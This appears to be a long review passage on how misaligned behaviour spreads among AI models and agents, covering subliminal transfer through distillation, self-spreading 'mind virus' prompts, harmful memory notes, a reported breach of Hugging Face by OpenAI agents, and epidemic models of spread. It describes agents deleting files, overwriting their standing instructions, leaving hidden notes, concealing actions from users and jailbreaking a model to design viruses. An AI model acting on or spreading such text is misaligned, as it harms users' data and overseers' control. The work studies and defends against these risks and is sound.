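According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between copies of the same model. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in digit networks, where accuracy was 75% with shared starting weights and under 10% without them. However, according to a DAIR.AI Academy summary, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, the *Nature* version added a digit experiment in which traits passed between models with different starting weights.

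Tang and colleagues provide much broader evidence that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on numbers generated by teachers that had a favourite animal, and counted how many students ended up preferring that animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows results for Pythia models, and the other architecture in the last row is OLMo. The gains it lists include only students that beat every control.

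| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. But the typical gain between unrelated models is tiny, and most of those students don't beat the controls. Some of the strongest results in Pythia came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language. The models were small and hadn't had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The traits were mostly preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours.

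The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' tests of every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When the teacher and student were different models, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned, even though the researchers had picked the numbers most likely to affect each student. Effects as small as those in the lower rows of the table would be hard to detect in an experiment of that size.

Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on traits more readily than they pick them up, while others do the opposite. A company might test its model's outputs by training another copy of the same model on them. Even if the copy shows no sign of the trait, a different model trained on those outputs might still pick it up.

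Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words it chose. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This transfer is arguably less subliminal, because those probabilities include the one for the word "bear". In a test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

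### Agents that learned to delete files

Models can pass on dangerous behaviour as well as harmless traits such as a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis built a teacher agent with a strong tendency to delete files. They recorded it doing apparently safe tasks, removed every record containing an explicit deletion keyword and trained a student on the rest. The student's deletion rate reached 100%, compared with a baseline of 5%. This result is for what they call homogeneous distillation, which presumably means that the teacher and student were the same kind of model.

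In a second experiment, the teacher used ordinary shell commands and preferred `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, to other commands that do the same job. Students chose `chmod` first 30% to 55% of the time, compared with 0% to 10% before. The transfer was strongest from large models to small ones. Models of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so either this is another case of transfer between different models or the records contained clues that the keyword filter missed.

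The keyword filter seems quite likely to have missed some clues. An agent that is about to delete something may first list a folder or check what a file contains, and those steps can stay in the record after the filter removes the deletion itself. A list of numbers has much less room for such clues. The reported rates are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small number of test tasks. Even so, a company that trains agents on records of other agents' work would have the same problem wherever the signal came from, because its keyword filter would not have stopped it.

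### What open weights change

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public Qwen model, the model picks up a bad trait, and the company publishes a dataset the model wrote. A second company, unaware of the first, then fine-tunes its own copy of the same Qwen model on that dataset. Both companies have followed ordinary practice, but together they have recreated the conditions of the owl experiment.

If Qwen's 69% share of new derived language models also held for the models that write training data, a teacher and a student picked at random would both come from Qwen about 48% of the time. They would share the same starting weights less often, because there are hundreds of Qwen models. None of these studies measures how often developers train on the outputs of a model with the same starting weights as their own, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

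Governments argue about a different kind of distillation, in which a Chinese laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of a closed US model. Hidden traits should pass only weakly in this case because the two models have different starting weights. The student model can still learn anything visible in the text.

Anyone with a teacher model's weights can also calculate its full word probabilities, which the provider of a closed model can withhold. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, traits passed more consistently through probabilities than through text, so access to them may matter more as developers adopt training on probabilities.

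Closed developers also distil from their own models. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, say that distillation is the basis for both transferring abilities between model generations and compressing large models into smaller ones. They warn that a politically biased model could pass on its bias through code or mathematical reasoning it writes to train its successor. A closed developer that trains the successor from the same base model meets the condition for strong transfer as fully as two companies that share a Qwen model. The developer should at least know which model wrote the data, whereas someone who downloads a public dataset may not.

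None of these studies reports subliminal transfer outside an experiment. A real case would be hard to recognise, because the training data would look normal and a strange trait in a student could have many other causes. To identify the teacher as the source, a developer would have to train a second student on similar data from a teacher without the trait. Few would have reason to do this unless they already suspected the teacher.

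## Spread between agents that exchange messages or share memory

Agents can pick up misaligned behaviour from one another without any training. One agent may persuade another in plain messages, send it harmless-looking text that biases it, or leave a note that an agent in a later session reads and follows. The second agent's weights stay the same, and only the text it reads changes. A developer can therefore remove the behaviour by deleting every copy of that text, whereas a model that learned a bad trait in training has to be retrained or replaced. But the text can reach a new agent in seconds, even one that runs on a different model.

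### Persuasion within a team of coding agents

The most detailed test of open persuasion is the six-agent coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues. They use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. They planted two fairly benign ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, world dominance by one country and AI dominance over humans.

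The researchers first searched for system prompt wording that would spread the idea. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a set of prompts, and the researchers scored each version by how fully the other agents took up the idea. They carried the best versions into the next round and usually ran nine rounds. In the experiment itself, the agent with the planted idea could only send direct messages. Another model graded each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as affected only if it scored 3, meaning its notes clearly argued for the idea.

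Agents running on the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models and on the closed Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI dominance, but those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, so the results don't separate open models from closed ones. The comparison also favours the models that resisted, because the researchers tuned the harmful prompts on Gemini 3 Flash after the same search failed on Haiku. A search aimed at GPT-5.4 might have found wording that worked. The researchers didn't tune the prompts for DeepSeek or Qwen either, but both adopted the idea. The benign ideas spread on every model, except that DeepSeek's agents didn't record the one about AI welfare in their memory files, apparently because of limited ability.

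Affected agents often dropped their assigned work. In one run, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 started writing code to translate the clicks of sperm whales. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash that adopted AI dominance wrote its slogans into shared files and startup scripts, and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. In one of 20 runs, an agent also sent commands to the cloud service hosting its machine. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but unauthorised changes to startup scripts would be a problem on a company's computers.

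The researchers also tried a second communication pattern, in which the planted agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest. Adoption was much lower because the idea seldom got past the agent in the middle. Much of the spread in the first pattern had come from one persistent agent messaging five others directly. An idea that takes over a small team may therefore not spread through a large network.

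### Chains of agents that meet once

To test spread over longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged a series of meetings between pairs of agents. In each meeting, the two agents take ten turns each, and the researchers then wipe both agents' context but keep their files. One file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's personality and standing instructions and loads at the start of every session. This arrangement is copied from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. If the second agent's files now contain material likely to make it pass the idea on, it meets a fresh agent, and the chain continues for up to ten meetings.

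The prompts from the coding experiment did badly in the chain. Those for AI dominance and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and even the ones that lasted ten meetings kept little of the original belief. The researchers then searched for prompts better suited to the chain. Some kept most of their content over ten meetings, but many drifted. For example, a message that agents depend on American technology became a remark that they run on Linux and a common type of processor, and a call to defend AI rights became a general promise to take other minds seriously.

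As the messages drifted, they kept spreading about as well as before, but the original belief faded. Agents restated it in their own words, usually in a milder form, and mixed it with the default instructions in SOUL.md. This gives some protection against planted harmful beliefs.

Prompts that told each agent to copy the text word for word drifted much less. The researchers used this kind of prompt for four viruses that carry an action instead of a belief. The first adds a text file promoting a cryptocurrency, the second secretly marks files that a programmer saves to a project, the third deletes files from the user's home folder, and the fourth downloads and runs a script from an unknown source. Each includes an innocent explanation for its action. In the file-deletion virus, for example, the explanation is that the agents are on a shared machine that the last user left in a mess.

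The table shows how often an agent carrying one of these viruses passed it on at a meeting.

| Agent carrying the virus | Passed it on | Failed because the carrier didn't spread it | Failed because the other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with the virus planted in SOUL.md | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent that saved it in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent that saved it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

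About 88% of the later carriers had saved the virus in SOUL.md, so the average transmission probability after the first meeting was about 50%. At that rate, the number of carriers would keep growing if each one met more than about two unaffected agents. Carriers that saved the virus elsewhere mostly didn't try to pass it on, because they weren't shown the text when the next session began. An agent that can edit its own standing instructions is therefore much easier to turn into a carrier that spreads the virus.

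GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both resisted AI dominance, but both spread the action viruses, at roughly similar rates. A model's refusal to endorse an openly harmful belief is thus weak evidence that it will refuse a harmful action presented as routine maintenance. However, a virus meant to steal secrets never spread on Haiku, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the virus was in its own SOUL.md, deleting the text and warning the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant.

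Spread also depended on the agent's situation. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to affect than those with the default one. Agents with coding tasks passed the viruses on less often, mainly because leftover task files led them to resume work. Presenting the conversation as part of a social network also lowered the rate considerably.

In a longer test of 20 meetings, some copies of the action viruses changed as agents passed them on, and a few of the changed versions spread better than the originals. One had softer commands, and another carried a growing list of the agents that had passed it along. These improvements came from selection rather than design, because versions that failed to spread dropped out of the chain. This suggests that a large network could produce more contagious versions without an attacker's help.

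### The effect of a short warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the default SOUL.md. It told the agent that some other agents had caught "mind viruses", and that it should refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. With this warning, the action viruses stopped spreading completely. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the affected agent to remove the virus from its file.

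The researchers ran their search against the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, and after 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts, no virus had spread beyond one meeting. The warning therefore gives almost complete protection against the kind of virus they could make. It probably works because these viruses depend on an explicit request to spread the message, which the warning tells agents to refuse. Someone might still bypass the warning with a jailbreak that makes an agent ignore its system prompt, or with a message that spreads without an explicit request.

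### Drift in competitive games

Models can also become more hostile through ordinary interaction, even when no self-copying idea is involved. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,500 three-player games. In these games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose between cooperating and protecting their own score. Each game had five rounds, and the players exchanged short messages before each choice.

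Before and after the games, the researchers gave the models yes-or-no questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism. They tracked one player with neutral instructions. In some games, the other two players had the same neutral instructions. In others, one was told to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the tracked player's average change on four anti-social traits, on a 100-point scale.

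| Model | Neutral opponents | One benevolent and one malicious opponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | 1.3 |

The last column comes closest to measuring contagion, because competition alone changed the scores even when all the players were neutral. The effect is large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other two. All four models have open weights, so openness can't explain the differences between them.

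These results come from questionnaires that the models answered while the game was still in their context. A model that agrees with more ruthless statements after a game may not act more ruthlessly in its next task. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the neutral player went on to affect anyone else, so their results can't show whether the effect fades with distance.

Reminding a model of its instructions often made the drift worse. Llama's psychopathy score rose by 46 points when the researchers repeated the system prompt on every turn, compared with 35 points when they didn't. That prompt describes the model as "a competitive game player", which may be part of the reason. When they added statements the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, the score rose by only 1 point. Together with the success of the virus warning, this suggests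 that a reminder works when it describes the behaviour the operator wants, and that repeating the original instructions may not help.

### Bias carried by unrelated numbers

In the games and the coding experiment, a person reading the messages could see what was happening. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias can spread through text that doesn't mention it. This resembles subliminal learning, except that the text goes into a model's prompt instead of its training data.

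They first used the system prompt of a small open-weight model to tell it to favour each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, favouring 613 made the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers then arranged six agents in a line, with each agent talking only to the next, and told the first to love the chosen number and to spread that love. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal and discarded the conversations (under 1%) in which the target animal came up.

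Averaged over the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as an agent that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often. Both ratios make the effect look larger than it is, because the model almost never names lions to begin with. The strongest number raised the first agent's rate more than 1,386-fold, and since no rate can exceed 100%, the starting rate must have been below 0.08%. At 3.1 times that rate, the sixth agent would name the lion in fewer than one answer in 400.

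Talking about any number can also change a model's answers, so the researchers ran the same conversations with ten random numbers. The rate with the lion numbers was about 20 times as high as with the random numbers for the first agent, 6 times for the second, 5 for the third, 3 for the fourth, and 2 for the last two. At the sixth agent, the difference was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Letting replies travel back up the line had no clear effect.

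The researchers also tested three agents for a more worrying effect, a change in truthfulness, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third, which is about three of the test's 684 questions. Talking about numbers at all lowered the agents' accuracy much more, from 78.7% to between about 71% and 74%.

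Weckbecker and colleagues reasonably call the effect on truthfulness modest. It matters mainly because a filter that checks messages for harmful content would find nothing in them. The warning about mind viruses might not help either if an agent passed on a number without an explicit request. But the links between numbers and animals differ from model to model, so the bias should weaken or disappear when a message reaches an agent running on a different model.

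### Goals left in memory

An agent can also influence agents in later sessions by leaving them notes. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studies this with pairs of sessions. In the first, an agent has a misaligned goal and can write to persistent memory, but lacks the tool, permission or opportunity to act on the goal. In the second, a new agent with ordinary instructions receives an unrelated task, the first agent's notes, and the means to carry out the goal. A run succeeds if the first agent writes the goal down and the second acts on it.

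In one scenario, the first agent has read-only access to a software project, and its system prompt has led it to treat a folder of documents as a security risk. It leaves a note saying the folder should be deleted. The second agent's job is to save changes to the project, and it has permission to delete files. It follows the note and deletes the folder, which holds the team's only copy of its operating guides. The other scenarios range from rewording a user's email without permission to copying a model's weights to an outside machine.

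The researchers built 20 scenarios and tested 11 models. When the first agent's system prompt stated the misaligned goal, 58% of runs succeeded. When the prompt described only values, such as being slow to accept that anything is impossible, 18% did. (These figures leave out Claude Fable 5, because its provider's filters blocked 15 of the scenarios.)

The researchers prompted the first agent to be misaligned, using the prompt they had found worked best for each model and scenario. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use, and Das and colleagues claim only that it can happen. When they gave the first agent a neutral prompt, no run ended in the misaligned act. The second agent's behaviour is more informative, since it had ordinary instructions and still often acted on a harmful note. An agent whose misalignment came from training could presumably leave the same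 note, with similar results.

With a stated goal, the success rate ran from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are closed models, so here too the results don't divide by openness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been among the most resistant models in the mind-virus chains, where the harmful text came from another agent and included instructions to copy it. A memory note usually has no instructions to spread anything, and it appears in the agent's own records. These differences may explain the contrast, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. The results do show that a model that resists viral messages can still be vulnerable to bad notes.

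A note can also affect a different model from the one that wrote it. In the scenario about copying weights, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. A company that replaces a poorly aligned open-weight model with a safer closed one might therefore still see misaligned behaviour if it keeps the old memory files.

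The researchers also placed up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight tests in which the memory grew substantially, five notes remained almost fully effective to the end. The three that lost their effect had the most harmful goals, and in two of those cases an agent in an intervening session had flagged the note as suspicious. Subtler goals are more likely to survive because they don't look obviously wrong. In about half of the successful runs, the second agent didn't tell the user what it had done. Checking notes before an agent stores them reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

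Das and colleagues cite a few signs of similar behaviour outside their experiment. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude had left hidden notes to future instances of itself. OpenAI found that its models had written unauthorised instructions, including some to conceal mistakes, into the summaries that agents make when their context fills up.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations also influenced each other through shared notes. Das and colleagues report that the agents searched online for solutions when they could not solve their tasks. To coordinate, they used an internal package registry, a store from which programs download software components, as a message board. Agents in separate runs left notes there, which later agents read and built on.

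Das and colleagues compare the message board to persistent memory because the board carried goals from one agent's session into others. In the breach, unlike in their experiment, nobody had planted a misaligned goal in the first agent.

It is unclear how much the notes contributed, because some agents might have joined the attack without reading any. Finding out would require a comparison with agents that had no access to the board.

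The models were closed and ran on their developer's systems, so none of this required open release. Closed hosting probably helped afterwards, because one company held the records. If a different person had run each agent on a private computer, a full record would probably not exist.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another, had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Agents belonging to people with no connection to each other meet there, so it is one of the few places where researchers can look for mind viruses outside experiments.

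Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026. They removed one long-running spam campaign, which accounted for about half of the posts, and searched the rest for phrases such as "modify your soul". A language model then checked about 35,000 candidates and kept about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start something that would spread by itself.

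None of the attempts clearly succeeded. The most prominent was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum, save the request in memory and add the full invitation to all their future posts. Most of the copies came from seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals and were probably controlled by one person. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism did slightly better. Its installation command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, and activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing that command.

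The keyword search would have missed messages that spread without containing a request to pass them on, such as the numbers in *Thought Virus*. But the researchers got a similar result when they built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to design viruses for it. They found posts that affected one agent, but that agent's own posts mixed in too many other topics to affect the next. They had some success only when a post persuaded agents to run a script that replaced SOUL.md directly, which makes the attack partly an ordinary computer virus. This attack worked about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% on GPT-5.4 and not at all on Claude Haiku 4.5.

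### What open weights change

Open weights mainly affect who runs the agents and who can monitor them. If thousands of people run their own copies of a model, each decides what goes in the system prompt, including any warning, and which strangers may message the agent. A developer can instead train caution into the model, and Papadopoulos and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning. But anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model might weaken that training, perhaps by accident, as happens with refusal training.

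A company that hosts a closed model could notice the same odd paragraph appearing in many customers' sessions. Nobody can do this across private machines. Moltbook's owners can read what agents post, but not what the agents save in their files. However, hosting a model centrally helps only if someone monitors what it does. OpenAI itself was running the agents involved in the July breach, and they still got into Hugging Face's production systems.

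Cleaning up is also harder without a central operator. Once a large share of a network is affected, operators have to reset most of the affected agents at about the same time, or the rest will spread the idea again. A single provider could temporarily suspend all the agents it hosts, but thousands of separate operators would first have to learn of the problem and then agree on when to reset their agents.

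Open models also make it easier to produce mind viruses. Papadopoulos and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 for their search because Claude models refused to help. A few preliminary messages did get Claude Opus 4.6 to cooperate, and it then found the file-deletion virus that the search with Kimi had missed. But Anthropic could detect such use and close the account. An attacker who has downloaded the weights avoids that risk, and can also test a virus privately on the same model that its targets use.

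On the other hand, a network with many operators may have more varied agents, and variety seems to slow this kind of spread. Agents with different instructions would distort a message in different ways, and a number linked to lions in one model may have no such link in another. Variety will give less protection if most operators download the same few popular models, because their agents will then have much the same weaknesses.

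## Mathematical models of spread through a population of agents

Variety among agents may slow the spread of a message, but whether this is enough to end an outbreak depends on how many others each affected agent meets, how often a meeting passes the behaviour on, and how long agents stay affected. Epidemiologists combine these quantities in standard equations, which AI researchers began applying to agents in 2024.

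### The threshold for growth

Suppose an affected agent meets $k$ unaffected agents before someone resets it, and each meeting passes the behaviour on with probability $p$. On average it affects $kp$ others. This is the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still unaffected, and epidemiologists write it as $R_0$. If each newly affected agent also meets $k$ others, the next generation has $(kp)^2$ agents, the one after that $(kp)^3$, and so on. These numbers grow if $kp$ is above one and shrink if it is below one. When they shrink, the expected total, including the first agent, is

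$$1 + R_0 + R_0^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R_0}$$

When $R_0$ is 0.9, an outbreak affects ten agents on average, so spread just below the threshold of 1 can still cause considerable damage.

The condition $kp > 1$ is the same as $k > 1/p$, the rule Papadopoulos and colleagues give for mind viruses. For example, a virus that succeeds in 5% of meetings needs carriers that meet more than 20 others.

This rule also helps in interpreting their ten-meeting chains. At each step, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings, divided among the agents that had just become affected. That is a sensible way to measure $p$ at each step, but the virus would be much less likely to survive ten meetings along a single line of agents. If each agent met only one other and $p$ was 0.5, the virus would get through all ten meetings in only about one line in 1,000.

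Even when $R_0$ is above one, an outbreak can die out by chance. If each agent meets six others and $p$ is 0.30, $R_0$ is 1.8, but the spread still has about a 19% chance of ending early, including a 12% chance that the first agent affects none of them. A single outbreak that dies out is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

### Recovery and a shrinking pool

As an outbreak grows, affected agents increasingly meet others that already have the behaviour, so growth slows. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model is the standard way to include this effect. It divides a population into members who can still catch a disease, members who have it, and members who have recovered and can't catch it again. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind as the historical backbone of the field.

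Let $s$, $i$ and $r$ be the shares of agents in the three groups. If each agent meets $c$ others a day and affected agents recover at a rate of $\gamma$ a day, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -cp\,s\,i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = cp\,s\,i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

The affected share grows as long as $cps$ is larger than $\gamma$. An agent stays affected for $1/\gamma$ days on average and meets $k = c/\gamma$ others in that time, so at the start, when $s$ is close to one, this is the same as the earlier condition, $kp > 1$. The outbreak grows only while $s$ is above $1/R_0$. With $R_0$ at 2, it peaks when half the agents are still unaffected. By the end it has reached about 80% of all agents, compared with about 42% when $R_0$ is 1.3.

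The SIR model assumes that recovery brings immunity, which is doubtful for agents. If an operator deletes a harmful note from an agent's memory, the agent can pick it up again the next time it meets an agent that carries it. Adding an effective warning does make the agent immune. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also applies epidemic models to agents, without assuming lasting immunity.

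If recovered agents become susceptible again, the affected share settles at $1 - 1/R_0$ instead of falling to zero. That is 50% for an $R_0$ of 2 and 23% for an $R_0$ of 1.3. Operators who only delete the harmful text might have to keep deleting it indefinitely.

### The Agent Smith simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a model without immunity to agents that read images. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents holding it would tend to choose it and both agents in the pair would then produce harmful text. An agent recovered once newer images pushed the altered one out of its album.

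Let $c_t$ be the share of agents carrying the image in round $t$, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it to an unaffected partner when asking a question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

$$c_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\,c_t\,(1 - c_t)}{2}$$

The first term counts carriers that haven't recovered, and the second counts new carriers. A conversation can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't, which happens with probability $c_t(1 - c_t)$. The 2 is there because each conversation involves two agents.

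If $\beta > 2\gamma$, the share of agents carrying the image settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few carried it at the start. Otherwise the share falls to zero. This condition is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because a carrier asks the question in half its rounds and remains a carrier for $1/\gamma$ rounds, so $R_0$ is $\beta/2\gamma$. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, $R_0$ is 4 and three-quarters of the agents eventually carry the image.

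The time a behaviour takes to spread through a population of agents grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, spreading through a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than spreading through a million.

In the largest simulation, almost all of one million agents produced the harmful text within 32 rounds. The paper's summary describes an attack that starts from a single agent, but for this run the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, which barely changes the conclusion. They did start from one agent in runs with 256 agents. In those runs, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share producing the harmful text in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%, because agents lost the image sooner.

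The image also spread to almost every agent when half of them ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP. The researchers had designed it to work on both models. Variety therefore protects much less against an attacker who prepares for every common model. To design the image, the researchers had to calculate how small changes to it would affect each model's output, which requires the weights.

### The Prompt Infection town

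Text prompts infected no agents in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, spread a text prompt through simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running GPT-4o, a closed model. They replaced one agent's instructions with a prompt that told any agent reading it to repeat it, then had the agents talk in random pairs. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in the largest in about 11. The number of affected agents rose quickly and then levelled off, as the equations predict.

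The outcome depended heavily on memory. Before speaking, each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance, with importance rated by a model. The prompt contained text that tricked this model into rating its importance 10 out of 10. Without that text, the prompt scored 1.9 and the outbreak ended after three turns because agents no longer recalled it. In terms of the equations, the low score made agents recover before they could affect enough others to sustain the outbreak.

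Neither simulation is much evidence of how easily current agents would pass anything on, because developers have long since replaced the models used and the agents had little to do except talk to a new partner every round. Later researchers mostly adopted the method.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses similar equations with newer numbers. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time on Kimi-K2.5 and 84% of the time on Minimax-M2.5. The paper assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle, so an affected agent would affect 2.0 others per cycle on Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 on Minimax-M2.5. It also assumes that someone cleans up 5% of affected agents per cycle, and projects that about 95% of a population running Kimi-K2.5 would end up affected.

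Only the success rates come from experiments, though the contact and clean-up figures matter at least as much. If 5% of affected agents are cleaned up each cycle, an agent stays affected for 20 cycles on average. An attack with a 40% success rate would persist even if each affected agent had only one contact every seven cycles.

### A population running two models

Real agents run on many models, and some resist much better than others. Suppose each affected agent meets six others. A meeting passes the behaviour on with probability 0.30 if the receiving agent runs a susceptible model and 0.02 if it runs a resistant one, whichever model the sender runs. These numbers are invented. If a share $x$ of agents run the susceptible model, then

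$$R_0 = 6 \times [0.30x + 0.02(1 - x)] = 0.12 + 1.68x$$

| Share running the susceptible model | $R_0$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | Dies out almost at once |
| 40% | 0.79 | Dies out after affecting about five agents on average |
| 52% | About 1 | Threshold |
| 70% | 1.30 | Can keep growing |
| 100% | 1.80 | Can keep growing faster |

Releasing a model's weights can change the values in this formula, although the formula has no term for whether weights are public. If a free, susceptible open-weight model draws users from a resistant closed one and its share rises from 40% to 70%, $R_0$ rises from 0.79 to 1.30. If a resistant open-weight model replaces a susceptible closed one, the same shift happens in reverse. Either is plausible, since open and closed models did not differ consistently in resistance in the mind-virus experiments.

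A release can also raise $R_0$ without changing the shares. If cheap agents become more common and each agent meets eight others instead of six, $R_0$ at a 40% share rises to 1.06. Fine-tuning could also raise $R_0$ by weakening the resistant model. If that model's transmission probability rose from 0.02 to 0.08, $R_0$ would exceed one with six contacts and the same 40% share.

Repairing only some of the agents helps more against behaviour that spreads between them than against an ordinary flaw, because unrepaired agents are also safer when the agents they meet are resistant. With an ordinary flaw, each unrepaired copy keeps failing at the same rate. If 70% of agents run the susceptible model and its developer publishes a version as resistant as the other model, $R_0$ falls below one once just over a quarter of those agents' operators install it. A closed provider could still make the change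 faster.

### Hubs, clusters and chains

These calculations assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Memon and colleagues note that real populations rarely mix this evenly. In a demonstration by *EpidemIQs* (2025), a system of language-model agents that runs disease simulations, a few very well-connected members of the population considerably changed the course of a simulated epidemic.

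Hubs matter because an agent with many contacts is more likely to become affected and can then affect more agents. Suppose 90% of agents have three contacts each and 10% have 33. The average is still six, but 55% of all contacts are with hubs, so a newly affected agent has 19.5 contacts on average. The table shows the effect when 40% of all agents run the susceptible model.

| Contacts and models | $R_0$ |
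|---|---|
| Every agent has six contacts | 0.79 |
| 10% are busy, and 40% of them run the susceptible model | 2.6 |
| 10% are busy, and all of them run the susceptible model | 5.6 |
| 10% are busy, and none of them run the susceptible model | 0.56 |

The last two rows differ tenfold even though they have the same models in the same proportions. A company that can protect only a few agents should therefore start with those that communicate with the most other agents, such as one that assigns tasks.

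Clustering can help or hinder the spread of the behaviour. If agents on the susceptible model mostly meet each other, say in five of their six contacts, each affected agent affects about 1.5 other such agents. The behaviour can then spread among them, even though each would affect only 0.79 others in an evenly mixed population. This could happen if the users of one popular agent program all joined the same network. But in a closed team of seven, an affected agent's contacts are also each other's contacts, so few new agents are soon left to affect. The behaviour can spread further only if an affected agent also talks to outsiders.

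In a chain, each agent passes messages only to the next, so $R_0$ can't exceed one and a single resistant agent can end the spread. Lee and Tiwari tested an attack on software in which agents handle a document in sequence. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when every agent saw all of it.

The number of contacts can vary widely even in similar workplaces. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that never message each other but read and write files that their users exchange. The average assistant received 1.2 files from others in the quietest simulations and 4.6 in the busiest. The average number of files passed on is the same, so the $1/p$ rule suggests that, to keep spreading, an attack would have to succeed in more than 83% of exchanges in the quietest simulations but only 22% in the busiest. The true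 threshold is somewhat higher, because assistants pass on some files before they become affected.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Equations with a fixed $p$ assume that what spreads stays roughly the same, but messages often change. The mind-virus chains showed that a belief can fade while a milder message keeps spreading, so a model that counts carriers would overstate the harm. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a few failed attacks, where the image kept spreading but agents stopped producing the harmful text. Attackers can work around this drift. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, affected assistants send each new file to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the original instructions.

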